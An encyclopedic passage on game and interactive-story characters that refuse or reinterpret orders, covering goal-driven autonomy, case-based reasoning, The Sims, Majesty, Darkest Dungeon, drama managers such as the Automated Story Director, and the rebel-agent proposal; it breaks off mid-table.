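# Non-player characters that refuse orders: motivation discrepancies in interactive narrative

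## Why a game character might need to say no

A non-player character, or NPC, is a character that software controls in a game or interactive story. Shopkeepers, rivals, and companions who travel with the player's hero are common examples. An interactive narrative is a story whose course or outcome depends partly on what its audience does. In most such stories the NPCs do as they are told, but some designers and researchers have built characters that refuse orders that conflict with what they supposedly care about.

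In a fantasy game, a player might lead a small party that includes a knight described as "lawful good", and order her to steal a purse from the altar of a shrine. An order, here, is any goal, plan or action that a player, an author or a piece of story software assigns to a character. A motive is a lasting disposition in the character's model, such as a trait, a value, a need or an emotional memory, that exists apart from any order. The order to steal the purse conflicts with the knight's lawful good disposition.

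Her label comes from the tabletop game Dungeons & Dragons. Gary Gygax's *Players Handbook* (1978), written for the advanced version of the game, placed characters on two axes, law against chaos and good against evil, with a neutral position on each. Players call the nine combinations alignments. An alignment is about the simplest way to write down a motive, since it takes only two words on a character sheet. At the table, a player reads them and decides how the knight behaves, and the Dungeon Master, who referees the game, decides whether the behaviour fits. A computer game has neither person, so if the knight is to balk at the altar, the software has to make her do it.

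Suppose a player orders a character to steal a purse from pilgrims, an hour after she gave her last coins to a beggar. If she obeys, the player learns that her goodness has no effect on what she does. If she just stands still, the result is hardly better, because the player can't tell whether she is refusing or the game has a bug. Software that ignores a command is usually broken, so the sensible response is to click again and then reload the saved game. The player has to be able to see that the refusal comes from her. She could say, for example, that the money belongs to the pilgrims and offer to pay for supper herself.

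### Believability, and whose orders they are

The knight could lose believability, which is the audience's willingness to treat a character as someone with a mind and reasons of its own. Bates (1994), in *The Role of Emotion in Believable Agents*, borrowed the term for computing from novelists, actors and above all animators. A believable character, Bates explained, must give the illusion of life, so that the audience can suspend disbelief, but it need not be honest or reliable. Bates also argued that people care about a character because of its apparent desires and its feelings about what happens to those desires.

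Bates belonged to the Oz Project, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University that studied interactive drama. Another member, Mateas (1999), in *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents*, distinguished believability from realism using the example of Bugs Bunny, who is believable but not realistic. One of his requirements for believable characters is self-motivation, meaning that they pursue their own drives whether or not anyone is interacting with them. A knight who moves only when the player clicks fails that requirement. A knight with her own desires can still carry out nearly every order, and problems arise only when an order conflicts with a desire.

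According to *Greasing the wheels*, part of a survey of research on lifelike characters, one unbelievable action in ten is often enough to break the illusion. That figure sounds more like a practitioner's rule of thumb than a measurement. Designers writing in Game Developer said the illusion breaks when a character reacts in a way that makes no sense or doesn't react at all. Both the thieving knight and the frozen knight would break it. Phoebe Sengers, in an essay on socially situated AI, complained that the usual ways of modelling agents produce behaviour that is fragmented, lifeless and incomprehensible. Her complaint applies to refusals too, because however carefully the knight's software weighs law, charity and loyalty, the player sees only a woman standing in a doorway if none of that weighing appears on screen.

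Characters take orders from the game's author as well as the player. The author may need a knight to betray the party in the third act, and can either script the betrayal or leave it to a drama manager, which is software that monitors the story and steers it. According to Mateas, a drama manager can, for example, change the simulated world, add or delete characters, and induce characters to pursue a course of action.

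The audience sees a player's order differently from an author's. A player knows what she asked for, so the knight's refusal is itself an event in the story. Nobody in the audience hears the author's order. If the knight refuses it, the audience notices only that the plot has changed, and if the knight obeys it against her character, the audience sees an unexplained betrayal. The author also has more to lose from a refusal, which may prevent the intended ending, whereas the player loses some control over one companion. In *Modeling the Internal Monologue*, Kyle Mitchell says the design of narrative agents often involves a trade-off between authorial control and character agency. He thinks there is a middle way, in which an authored story emerges from characters simulated in enough depth.

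### Plans, expectations and changes of goal

Several of the research systems that can refuse orders grew out of automated planning and use its vocabulary. A state is a description of the world at one moment, for example that the knight is at the door and the purse is on the altar. An action turns one state into another. A goal is a state that the agent should bring about, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads there from the present state. The plan for the theft is to walk to the altar, take the purse, walk back and hand it over. In the classical planning problem, as Aha (2018) describes it in *Goal Reasoning*, nothing monitors the plan while it runs and the agent cannot change its goal.

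Such a planner cannot represent the knight's honesty. A designer could forbid the action of taking other people's property, but then the planner would find no plan, report a failure and leave her standing in the doorway. The same ban would keep her from breaking open a locked medicine chest to save a child. A flat ban also cannot represent what later editions of Dungeons & Dragons allow, which is that a lawful good character may regret breaking her code even when she recognises that breaking it was good.

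Aha is interested in worlds too rich for a designer to write down the right goal for every situation in advance. If a designer could do that, he observes, an agent could choose a goal by looking it up. A game in which the player can order almost anything at almost any time looks like one of these richer worlds. Aha uses the term "goal reasoning" for the process by which an agent keeps reconsidering its goals and sometimes changes them. One of his examples is the stormtrooper in *The Force Awakens* who witnesses a horrific event and changes sides. The stormtrooper changes his objective rather than making a new plan for the old one.

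Goal-driven autonomy (GDA), which Molineaux, Klenk and Aha described in 2010, is a simple model of how an agent might do this. Its planner produces a plan ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ and a list of expectations ⟨χ₁, …, χₙ⟩, where χᵢ describes the states the agent may expect after action aᵢ. While the plan runs, the agent goes through four steps.

Suppose the player asks the knight to fetch a lantern from the mill across the river, and she is glad to go. Her plan begins with walking to the bridge, after which she expects to be at the river with the bridge in front of her.

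1. Discrepancy detection compares what the agent observes after each action with the expectation for that action. The knight reaches the river and the bridge is gone.
2. Explanation generation proposes a cause. The water is high and the planks have been swept downstream, so a dam has probably burst.
3. Goal formulation takes the discrepancy, the explanation and the present state and produces a new goal. The mill lies in the path of the flood, so the new goal is to have the miller safe on high ground.
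4. Goal management decides which of the pending goals the planner should work on next. The rescue goes first and the lantern stays on the list. The planner then returns a new plan with new expectations, and the cycle starts again.

The knight still means to bring the lantern, and the player would probably have told her to save the miller anyway, so she hasn't refused an order. The explanation step matters because the right goal depends on why the bridge is missing. If bandits had burnt it, she would have needed a different goal, such as warning the village. An agent that could change only its plan, but not its goal, would have looked for a ford, fetched the lantern and left the miller to the flood.

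Suppose the same knight returns to the shrine with orders to steal the purse. She finds it on the altar and picks it up. Ordinary GDA would let her complete the theft, because its expectations describe only the world, and everything she observes matches them. To stop her, the software must also compare the order with her motives. Coman and Muñoz-Avila addressed this missing comparison in 2014, when they coined the term "rebel agent".

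### Solving a problem by remembering one

Aha notes that GDA does not specify how an agent carries out any of the four steps. An agent that finds a bridge missing could infer that a dam has burst by recalling an earlier missing bridge. This is case-based reasoning, or CBR, which solves a new problem by finding the most similar stored episode and adapting what worked then. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe a physician whose patient reminds him of someone he treated two weeks earlier. If the two patients share important symptoms, and not just hair colour, he can start from the earlier diagnosis and treatment.

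A stored episode is a case. Watson and Marir, in *Case-Based Reasoning*, say that a case typically holds a problem (the state of the world when it occurred), a solution, an outcome, or some combination of them. Aamodt and Plaza divide the work on a new problem into four processes, and the knight at the river can go through all of them:

- Retrieve: she finds the stored case most like the present one, a spring when a dam burst above a shepherd's hut.
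- Reuse: she borrows its explanation and its solution, which was to lead the shepherd uphill, and puts the miller in the shepherd's place.
- Revise: she tries the solution and repairs it where it fails. The riverside path is under water, so she takes the ridge.
- Retain: she stores the new episode, ridge included, for next time. A failure is worth keeping too, along with the reason for it, so that she doesn't repeat the mistake.

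Retrieval needs a measure of likeness. A common method, which López de Mántaras, McSherry and colleagues, in *Retrieval, reuse, revision, and retention in case-based reasoning*, describe, scores each feature of a case separately and then takes a weighted average:

similarity = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here sᵢ is the local similarity of feature i, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), and wᵢ is the importance of that feature. Suppose the knight remembers two episodes with a lost bridge and compares each with today's situation on three features. Today the river stands at 9 on a ten-point scale, the bridge has been swept away, and it is autumn. The local similarity for the river is 1 minus one-tenth of the difference in height. The other two features score 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

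| Feature | Weight | Burst dam | Local similarity | Bandit raid | Local similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River height | 5 | 8 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Damage to bridge | 3 | swept away | 1 | burnt | 0 |
| Season | 2 | spring | 0 | autumn | 1 |

The burst dam scores (5 × 0.9 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 0.75, and the bandit raid scores (5 × 0.4 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 0.40. The software can pick the case with the highest score or accept every case above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, it accepts only the dam.

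The choice of case depends heavily on the weights. If the season has a weight of 8 and the other two features 1 each, the raid scores higher, 0.84 to 0.19, and the knight goes looking for bandits while the water rises. Watson and Marir call setting the weights the biggest problem with this approach. A good match can also mislead. López de Mántaras and colleagues describe SWALE, a program that explained surprising events by adapting old explanations and was named after a champion racehorse that died without warning. Starting from the rock singer Janis Joplin's drug overdose, one line of reasoning attributed the horse's death to performance-enhancing drugs, a plausible explanation that later investigation did not support. The method has lasted nonetheless, and *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (2025) builds on the same four phases for agents that run on large language models.

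### Questions to ask of a character that refuses

Designers have implemented refusal in very different ways, which can be compared using four questions. The first is how the software stores the character's motive, which might be as a label, a number, a rule, a set of remembered episodes or a paragraph of text. The second is who can change the motive, because if the player can rewrite it mid-scene, the character won't keep refusing for long. The third is when the software checks for a conflict, which might be on receiving the order, while planning, before each action or only after the character has acted. The fourth is what the character does next. She might argue, stall, obey grudgingly, walk off or take up another goal, and the player experiences these as very different scenes.

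Mateas judges a believable character by how the audience perceives it, not by how many problems it solves. A program that detects every conflict correctly may still baffle players, so conflict detection and believability need separate tests.

Tabletop alignment systems already have answers to most of these questions. A character's motive is written as two words on a sheet, and the Dungeon Master can change them. Under the second edition of the advanced rules, a character who acted against her alignment too often could be given a new one and lose experience points, which characters need to advance. The rules can penalize the knight after she takes the purse, but they don't make her refuse it, and the players at the table are the only judges of whether any of this is convincing.

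## Commercial games in which characters disobey the player

Without a Dungeon Master, a designer who wants characters to disobey needs a variable in the program to trigger it. In *The Sims* the variable is a character's mood, and in *Darkest Dungeon* it is stress. In *Majesty* the player cannot give direct orders and has to offer heroes a reward that interests them.

### Needs and moods in The Sims

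In *The Sims* (2000), designed by Will Wright for the studio Maxis, the player runs a household of simulated people, or Sims, and clicks on objects such as the fridge, shower or bookcase to send Sims to them. Every Sim has eight needs: hunger, comfort, hygiene, bladder, energy, fun, social contact and pleasant rooms. Brown, in his video series Game Maker's Toolkit, explains that each need runs from −100 to +100 and decays at its own rate until the Sim does something about it. In the game's manual, Bentley (2000) says that mood is roughly the average of the needs, though he calls the real formula "fiendishly complicated".

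A Sim without orders looks after her own needs, by a method known as needs-based action selection. Forbus and Wright (2001), in *Some notes on programming objects in The Sims*, explain that the objects in the house hold most of the information. For each thing a Sim can do with an object, the object stores a procedure for doing it, a check on whether it is possible, and an "advertisement", which is a set of numbers for the needs it will satisfy. A toilet advertises up to 70 points for bladder. Feeding the fish in an aquarium advertises between 1 and 11 points of fun, and the figure rises in a straight line with the Sim's playfulness. If playfulness runs from 0 to 10, a Sim with p points of it gets an offer of

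fun = 1 + (11 − 1) × p / 10 = 1 + p

so a solemn Sim with 2 points sees 3 points of fun in the fish, and a playful one with 9 points sees 10. The Sim then picks whatever will make her happiest at that moment. She has nothing else to weigh against a high number. Forbus and Wright built a machine called the Joy Booth that advertised strongly for fun, social contact and mood, and in early versions Sims went on using it until they collapsed.

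An order from the player skips this competition. It joins a queue of up to eight actions and displaces anything the Sim chose for herself, "because after all, you paid money for this game", as Bentley puts it. But Bentley warns that Sims in a bad enough mood won't listen to the player, and that a Sim must be in a good mood to look for a job or practise a skill.

Suppose a player tells an unemployed Sim to look for work in the newspaper. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that mood is a plain average and that anything below zero counts as bad. These values are invented for the example:

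| Need | At the first order | After a meal, television and a visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | −50 | 70 |
| Comfort | 10 | 10 |
| Hygiene | −20 | −20 |
| Bladder | 40 | 40 |
| Energy | −30 | −30 |
| Fun | −80 | 30 |
| Social | −70 | 10 |
| Room | 0 | 0 |
| Mood | −25 | about 14 |

In The Sims, a Sim refuses an order when her bars for hunger, fun and social contact are red. The player can see why from the bars, and because Sims grumble and show what is bothering them in thought balloons. After some food and company, she accepts the same order.

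The kind of job doesn't affect whether a Sim agrees to look for work. A hungry Sim will refuse to look for a job even in medicine. One of the ten careers in the manual is crime, which starts with picking pockets. Openings appear at random and the lowest jobs require no skills, so a Sim with the maximum score for niceness can become a pickpocket if she has eaten well.

Mood blocks only some orders. According to the fan-written Sims Wiki, a depressed Sim refuses to look for a job or do most skill-building activities, such as chess. If she already has a job, she won't leave on her own when the carpool arrives, but she will go if the player prompts her.

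The game also avoids some refusals by removing the order from the menu. Forbus and Wright explain that when an action's availability check fails, the player can't select it and the Sim can't choose it for herself. The option to propose marriage, for example, appears only when the proposing Sim is strongly attracted to the other. If she isn't, the player doesn't see her refuse and may not realise that the option is missing because of her feelings.

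Visitors explain their refusals more fully. A neighbour who declines an invitation to move in might say that the house is too small, that the two Sims don't know each other well enough, or that she is in a bad mood. The first two answers are objections to the invitation itself, and the player learns much more about her from them than from a missing menu item.

Before the game's release, Maxis had considered tracking feelings over longer periods. Its design page *Jefferson* (1997) lists current, daily, weekly and lifetime happiness. But GameSpot's *The Sims 2 Designer Diary #3* describes Sims before the sequel as living "in the moment", and says the new ones will have moods that also reflect memories and hopes. Personality traits in the first game last, but they mostly affect what a Sim enjoys and what she does when left alone.

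### Paying heroes in Majesty

In *Majesty: The Fantasy Kingdom Sim*, also from 2000, the player is a monarch who recruits heroes from guilds. After that, as MobyGames' *Majesty* puts it, "their will is their own". To have a monster killed or a region explored, the player places a bounty on it and waits for a hero to take an interest. Genesis Temple's *Kings are the slaves of Real-Time Strategy*, a retrospective with the designer Jim DuBois, traces the game's rangers, rogues, warriors and wizards to the Dungeons & Dragons rulebooks of the 1990s.

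Here, a hero's motives depend on their profession. Rangers are keener on exploring, while rogues care about gold, so a bounty on an unexplored forest might attract a ranger while the rogues carry on with their own business. The rogues show their refusal only by not going, and the player can use money to persuade them.

The heroes come closer than the characters in *The Sims* to considering what the player wants done, because their response depends on the kind of task as well as their own condition. But a rogue's taste for gold only makes some tasks more attractive to him than others. It gives him no reason to think a task is wrong, so a large enough reward should get him to do nearly anything.

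Players of *Majesty* are unlikely to mistake an idle rogue for broken software, because they were never led to expect that he would obey. In a GameSpot interview about the sequel, *Majesty 2*, the producer Alexey Kozyrev called indirect control the core concept and announced new "incentive flags" to go with it. GameSpot's reviewer later described the player's job as bribing the populace, and thought that issuing royal edicts felt more kingly than telling nobodies how to chop wood. The reviewer's main complaint was the repetitive missions.

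### Stress in Darkest Dungeon

In *Darkest Dungeon* (Red Hook Studios), the player gives ordinary orders to a small party of adventurers, who obey until they lose their nerve. Sigman and Bourassa (2015) say in *Game Design Deep Dive* that they were reacting to role-playing games in which a player can send a hero with one hit point left to face a terrifying monster. They began to ask how the hero would feel about it, and whether a hero able to fight would also be willing to.

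Each hero has a stress meter, which rises with critical hits, strange objects in the dungeon and friction within the party. When it reaches 100, the game makes a check. A hero who fails acquires an affliction and becomes selfish, abusive, hopeless, paranoid, fearful, masochistic or irrational. The game criticism site The Gemsbok gives the base chance of an affliction as 75%. A hero who passes gets a virtue instead, such as courage or focus, and may rally the others. If a hero's stress reaches 200, he risks a fatal heart attack.

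An afflicted hero often acts without orders. A fearful one may back away or be too terrified to attack, a selfish one may keep treasure for himself, and a masochistic one may refuse healing.

Suppose a crusader has 85 stress and is badly wounded. The player orders the party's healer to treat him on her next turn, but a monster first lands a critical hit that adds 20 stress. This takes him past 100, so the game makes the check. He fails, becomes masochistic and refuses treatment when the healer reaches him. If all seven afflictions were equally likely, the chance of failing the check and becoming masochistic would be 0.75 × 1/7, or about 11%. With the same order, wound and healer, he would have accepted treatment if he had passed the check. He would also have accepted it at 85 stress, before the monster hit him.

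The player sees much of this happen. Sigman and Bourassa at first wanted to avoid a plain meter, but they decided that players needed to see stress, with each change shown as a number. When stress reaches 100, the game announces with a banner that it is testing the hero's resolve, and after a pause the result fills the screen. The hero also makes a remark before nearly every disobedient act, and a symbol over his head shows that he is acting on his own. Red Hook's system allows separate remarks for each combination of profession and affliction, so a selfish grave robber can sound different from a selfish bounty hunter.

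The designers deliberately don't list what each affliction can make a hero do. A player knows that the crusader has become masochistic, but has to learn from experience that he might refuse healing.

A stressed hero usually has to rest in town before he will cooperate again. Six activities there reduce stress, including drinking, gambling, prayer and meditation, but places are limited and heroes have their own preferences. A hero with a reputation for cheating can't get into the gambling room. According to The Gemsbok, the player has very few reliable ways to reduce stress during a fight.

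Stress is temporary and hardly counts as a motive. Red Hook added a lasting record of each hero's past afflictions, so a hero who has panicked before is likely to panic again. After a few expeditions, the player may come to think of that hero as nervous.

### When players accept disobedience

Sigman and Bourassa call the player's incomplete control a "central pillar" of their game, but it was awkward to design. PC Gamer's *How Darkest Dungeon got inspiration from Band of Brothers and Aliens* reports a conference talk in which Sigman described worrying that one character did 5% less damage than the others, when another system could "rob you of a turn entirely". He said that stress and afflictions still changed surprisingly little during the year when players could buy and test the unfinished game.

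Critics disagreed about the result. Destructoid's *In Darkest Dungeon, what doesn’t kill you only makes you more peculiar* says the odds could look unfair on paper but calls the system "never frustrating" in play. The critic at The Gemsbok liked managing stress as a resource, and liked the heart attacks at 200 stress, when the player may lose a hero, but objected to the afflictions at 100, which leave a hero in the party who won't follow orders. The designers enjoyed the angry tweets that some players sent when a favourite hero went on a drunken bender and left town for a while. These reactions don't show how many players thought of the heroes as people with their own reasons, since a player can be furious with a character and still believe in him.

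David "Rez" Graham, lead AI programmer on the original release of *The Sims 4*, worries more about players who can't see any reason at all. In PC Gamer's *Sims don't plan anything, says former Sims 4 developer*, he explains that Sims repeatedly choose the next thing they want. A player can plan a sensible evening for a Sim, but the Sim won't decide for herself to go to bed early. Graham always wanted Sims to plan, but others always rejected the idea, "rightfully so" in his view.

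Graham's reason, as theGeek reports it, is that a game character's thinking has to be obvious. He imagines a man on an escalator who has just realised he isn't supposed to be on the third floor. In a game, anyone watching would laugh and call his behaviour a bug. Graham also thinks Sims with too much autonomy would leave the player with nothing to do, "like watching a fish tank".

*Notes from Matt Brown's (EA/Maxis) invited talk* record similar advice from Maxis, which was to avoid faithfully modelling parts of a personality that matter little to the game. Red Hook's heroes have quite crude psychology compared with what a researcher might build, but the player gets a number, a banner, a symbol and a spoken line before a hero misbehaves.

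### Reluctance without objections

None of these games would compare an order to steal with the lawful good knight's honesty. Her reluctance would depend on how she felt when the order came. In *Darkest Dungeon*, nothing in the stress system would stop her from taking the purse from the altar with her stress at 20, but she might refuse a bandage after a bad fight. In *The Sims*, being in a good mood after a meal would be enough for her to start a career as a pickpocket.

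A designer could try to make up for this by adding 30 stress whenever the player orders her to steal. At 60 stress she would still take the purse, because her stress would rise only to 90, below the limit of 100. At 75 stress the order would push her over the limit, and she would have a 75% chance of an affliction that might or might not make her refuse. If monsters had already frightened her badly enough, she might refuse just as firmly an order to give a beggar some bread.

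## Story actors who take direction but must stay in character

A character who disobeys the author could ruin the ending, so two research projects in the 2000s tried to build characters who would follow the author's plot without appearing to take orders.

*Believable Agents and Intelligent Story Adaptation for Interactive Storytelling* (Riedl and Stern, 2006) describes a drama manager called the Automated Story Director. The US Army sponsored the work, and the prototype was a training exercise called IN-TALE. The player is an army captain who has to keep order in a foreign marketplace. One merchant, Saleh, complains that the soldiers are bad for business and warns of violence. His rival Hassan is friendly, but later leaves, returns with a hidden bomb and plants it at Saleh's place of business. The bomb is a dud, but it throws the market into panic.

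### From the plot to the shop floor

The author writes this plot as a plan whose steps are events in the story. Each step has preconditions and effects. For example, to plant a bomb, a character must have the bomb and be free to move. Afterwards, the bomb is in place and armed, and he no longer has it. A causal link connects the step that makes a condition true with the later step that needs it.

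Riedl and Stern, in *Failing Believably*, a companion paper, explain that the Story Director derives two kinds of order from the plan. Some orders tell a character to bring about the next event. Others tell characters to leave certain conditions alone, namely

{ c : some step s makes c true for a later step t, s has happened and t has not }

where the opening situation counts as a step that has already happened. A simplified version of the bomb plot gives these orders:

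| Point in the story | Goal for Hassan | Conditions the characters must not change |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Have the bomb | Hassan and his supplier are free, and the supplier has the bomb |
| Hassan has the bomb | Plant it | Hassan is free and has the bomb |
| The bomb is in place | None | The bomb is in place and armed |

Suppose Hassan is sweeping his shop without orders when the first goal arrives. Between orders, each of his everyday behaviours can bid to run next, and the program picks one at random, weighted by the bids. The strength of a bid depends on such things as the time of day. If the bids are 6 for sweeping, 3 for unpacking boxes and 1 for chatting, and the chances are proportional to the bids, he has a 60% chance of sweeping next.

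The order gives Hassan a result to achieve, and he chooses the method from several that the designers wrote in advance for acquiring an object. A second order requires that the captain never learn he has the bomb. If she is nearby, he can pick a method that involves another character, perhaps a bystander who creates a diversion while he slips away.

The chosen method has a list of requirements, which may include a place, an object or an emotional state. Hassan's software checks whether these are compatible with the requirements of sweeping. If they are, he can do both at once. Otherwise he can finish sweeping first or stop sweeping.

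Hassan would look odd if he suddenly dropped his broom and walked out, so he uses a short transition to make the change seem to the captain like his own decision. He might say, "I think sweeping can wait till tomorrow", or take an urgent phone call, real or pretended, and close the shop. Another transition brings him back to his daily routine afterwards.

### When the captain arrests Hassan

The player can talk to anyone, search people and make arrests at any time, so she can easily wreck the plot. Riedl, Stern and colleagues (2008), in *Dynamic Experience Management in Virtual Worlds for Entertainment, Education, and Training*, explain how the Story Director prepares for this. Before play begins, it looks for every causal link that the player could break and prepares a replacement plot for each one, trying four repairs in order:

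1. Keep the remaining events and add new ones that restore the broken condition.
2. Remove the events that depended on that condition and fill the gap.
3. Remove any situations that the author had marked as essential, if they depended on it too.
4. Throw away the rest of the plot and choose new goals from a list the author supplied.

If all four fail, the characters carry on without a plot.

Suppose the captain arrests Hassan before he has planted the bomb. The first repair is enough, because he has committed no crime and a magistrate can release him. But if she searches him and finds the bomb, he counts as a criminal and the magistrate can't release him. His accomplice Ayad then uses the arrest to stir up a riot. Either way, the market ends up in the chaos that the exercise is meant to give the trainee practice in handling.

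If a bomb squad disarms the first bomb, the simplest repair is for Hassan to fetch another. The supply of bombs is limited, so the Story Director eventually switches to something else, such as a sniper attack. The prototype generated a tree of more than 2,000 alternative plots, most of which differed in only a detail or two. At each point in the tree, the player had on average nearly three ways to break the current plot. Riedl and colleagues say that users sometimes found the repeated attempts "absurd, obsessive, or frustrating".

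These repairs also affect Hassan's believability. The planner searches for the shortest way back to the chaos in the market without checking whether a man who has just lost one bomb to the army would risk carrying a second.

The arrangement suits some characters better than others. It suits the wolf in a text game based on Little Red Riding Hood, which ran on the same software, because his appetite already fits the author's orders. The player is the hunter, and the author requires that the wolf or some other creature eat Red and Granny before the hunter rescues them. The wolf decides which of them to eat first, and he and Red improvise their own version of the famous conversation. If the hunter kills him early, a fairy can bring him back to life, and if the fairy is dead too, a monster called Grendel can eat Red and Granny instead. Riedl and colleagues report anecdotally that most players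 watched until it was time for the rescue, but some kept interfering until the Story Director stopped trying to have anyone eaten.

### Failing believably

Riedl and Stern allow only the player to break the plot. They assume that any change to the author's original plot makes it worse, so they forbid the other characters to do anything that would require repairing it. But these characters also choose goals of their own, and sooner or later one of them will choose a goal that conflicts with the plot.

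When the author's order conflicts with a character's own goal, the order stands and the character fails at his goal. Riedl and Stern call handling this well "failing believably". The character should avoid such conflicts where he can, and where he can't, he should act out a plausible explanation for giving up his goal.

Avoidance depends on a tree of goals and methods. Some goals require a character to complete every branch below them, while others let him choose one. Before the game starts, a program labels each method with the effects it will have whichever branches he picks, and the effects it might have. During play, the software blocks a method only if one of its certain effects would violate an order.

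This matters for Ali, a third character, who sees Hassan plant the bomb. Riedl and Stern accept that he might believably want to act, but the plot requires the bomb to stay armed and in place. Suppose the designers have given him three ways to protect the market: defuse the bomb, carry it away or clear people from the area. The software blocks the first two and leaves the third. If it had to block all three, Ali would need another goal, such as returning to his shopping, and the player might wonder why a decent man would ignore a bomb he had seen.

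Sometimes a character has already started an action when the story begins to rule it out. Suppose Saleh decides to attack Hassan, picks up a weapon and walks towards him, and then the story enters a stretch in which Hassan must stay unharmed. Saleh couldn't have known, because Riedl and Stern don't make characters look ahead through all the possible plots. A player's interference can cause the same conflict by switching the story to a plot with different requirements.

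When Saleh has to stop, his software starts a "restoration mode", a behaviour that he can't use at other times. In the simplest version, someone calls him away on more important business. In a more elaborate one, Hassan pleads with him until he relents. If the character has already upset a condition that the plot needs, the restoration mode must also put it right. For example, Saleh might be standing where Hassan is about to plant the bomb, when only Hassan and Ali are allowed to be there. He could leave because he suddenly remembers that he has forgotten something, or because another character sends him on an errand. Riedl and Stern would prefer an excuse that comes from his personality.

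The knight at the shrine gives her actual reason for refusing when she says that the money belongs to the pilgrims. But Saleh's excuse has to hide the actual reason, which is that the plot requires Hassan to be in good health. Hassan's plea may be moving, but it doesn't influence the decision, because the order stopped the attack before he spoke. Riedl and Stern present no test of whether audiences believe such excuses.

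### An actor with an earpiece

Assanie had worked on a similar problem at the University of Michigan four years earlier. In *Directable Synthetic Characters*, he compares the character he wants to an improvising actor with an earpiece. A director in a control room watches the whole world through cameras and tells the actor what has to happen, and the actor finds a believable way to do it.

Assanie distinguishes several ways a direction can go wrong. The new goal may be incompatible with an existing one, because both can't be true at once or a step towards one undoes something the other needs. It may be out of character. The audience may not understand the goal, or may understand it but find the switch to it abrupt. His proposed method deals with abrupt switches.

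He planned to adapt a type of computer-controlled fighter that his laboratory had built for the combat game *Quake*. Such a fighter normally uses hand-written preferences to pick the best goal for the situation. In Assanie's version, it would put that goal into an "improvisation set", pick the next best, and continue until it had a small menu. It would then look for the goal that followed most naturally from what it had been doing. Assanie suggests four rough measures of this:

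- how early the character's usual preferences would have selected the goal;
- how close the two goals are in the character's tree of goals;
- how similar the physical actions are that they involve;
- the author's notes on matters such as personality, emotion and how nearly finished a goal is.

If a direct change would look too sudden, the character can pursue an intermediate goal first. Suppose the knight is brushing her horse when the author orders her to open the castle gate to the enemy. She first feeds the horses by the gatehouse, which resembles what she is already doing and takes her to the right place, and then opens the gate. Hassan's transition explains why he has stopped sweeping, while the knight's makes it seem that she was already on her way to the gate. Neither transition gives the character a reason for the crime.

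Assanie recommends separating what a character can do from what she should do, so that there are enough goals to choose from. In one of his examples, a fighter has three styles of attack. In the ordinary design, only a fighter who hates his opponent can attack rabidly, and one who likes his opponent attacks only as needed. In the new design, all three styles are always available, and his feelings only make him prefer one of them. This makes him easier to direct, but it also weakens the motive, because a smoother transition might now outweigh the affection that used to rule out a rabid attack.

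Assanie proposed a direct test of believability, in which players would press a button whenever they thought someone was directing a character. Researchers could then compare the presses with a record of the actual directions. He described this as future work and gave no results. If players never pressed the button at the right moment, the test would show that the characters hid their orders well, but not that they could refuse them. Assanie later worked on *Haunt 2*, in which Magerko, Laird and colleagues combined complex AI characters with a story director.

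### Choosing how, but not whether

Designers working with the Story Director write a character's dispositions into its everyday behaviours and its ways of achieving goals. The character's software checks for conflicts between its behaviour and the plot, both when an order arrives and when the character chooses how to act, but it doesn't check whether the order suits the character's motives. Riedl and Stern mention that one character, Saleh, might be ordered to make the player distrust him, which he might not choose to do on his own. He can choose how to carry out the order but cannot refuse it.

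An author has good reasons to want characters that take direction. Riedl and Stern cite an observation by Aylett, another interactive storytelling researcher, that autonomous characters on their own don't always produce a story with a recognisable structure or a meaningful outcome. The need for direction is stronger in a training exercise. If Hassan thinks of the harm he might do and goes home, that might make a touching scene, but the captain gets no practice in calming a frightened crowd.

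A character who can't refuse may have to act against everything the audience knows about her. The lawful good knight could choose the quietest way to open the gate, and feed the horses beforehand, but her betrayal would still be unexplained. Yang, Gross and Wampfler raised this objection again in 2025 in *Steering Narrative Agents Through a Dynamic Cognitive Framework for Guided Emergent Storytelling*. They argue that planners keep a story to the author's design at the expense of the characters' agency and believability, while stories that emerge from believable characters often lack meaningful plot progression.

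The trade-off may be less strict when a person runs the story. Fisher, Siler and Ware (2025), in *Structure, Agency, and Improvisation in Human-Led Digital Interactive Narrative Exercises*, studied sessions led by human game masters and found a strong link between how participants perceived structure and how they perceived agency. This finding concerns the participants' own agency, and a player can feel free even when every non-player character follows orders.

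Some story planners add an act to the plot only if the character has a reason for it. *Using Out of Character Reasoning to Combine Storytelling and Education* (Linssen and Theune, 2012) proposed that the software playing a character should also reason like an actor, outside the role, and deal with conflicts by taking on a different personality where necessary. A knight ordered to betray someone could then turn out to be greedy, provided that nothing she had already done ruled it out. Her betrayal would make sense to the audience, but only because the software had changed her motive to suit the order.

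## The 2014 rebel agent: detecting a conflict between an order and a motive

In 2014, Alexandra Coman and Héctor Muñoz-Avila proposed the rebel agent, a character who keeps her motive and changes her goal. Making the knight greedy, by contrast, changes her motive to suit the order. They presented the idea at a workshop in Cork, whose papers appear in Leake and Lieber's *Proceedings of the Workshops of the 22nd International Conference on Case-Based Reasoning* (2014). Their paper's title describes the work only as a step "towards a framework". One or both of them restated the proposal in 2015, 2017 and 2026, and the definitions below come from those later papers.

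The 2014 rebel agent was based on goal-driven autonomy (GDA), in which an agent may change its goal when the world doesn't match its expectations. Muñoz-Avila's group had already built versions of GDA that used stored cases.

### Expectations and goals from stored cases

A case-based GDA agent looks up similar episodes instead of following a rule written for each surprise. The agent that Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha describe in *Case-Based Learning in Goal-Driven Autonomy Agents for Real-Time Strategy Combat Tasks* stores two kinds of case. An expectation case records the state the agent can expect to reach by performing an action. A mismatch case records which goal to pursue next when the actual state differs from the expected one.

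Suppose the knight is on her way to fetch the lantern from the mill. According to an expectation case from an earlier trip, the mill road leads to a standing bridge, with the river at 4 on the ten-point scale. Today she finds no bridge and the river at 9, so the mismatch consists of a missing bridge and 5 extra points of water. She compares it with the mismatches she remembers:

| Stored mismatch | Next goal |
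|---|---|
| Bridge missing, river 6 points higher than expected | Lead people near the river uphill |
| Bridge missing, river as expected | Warn the village about bandits |

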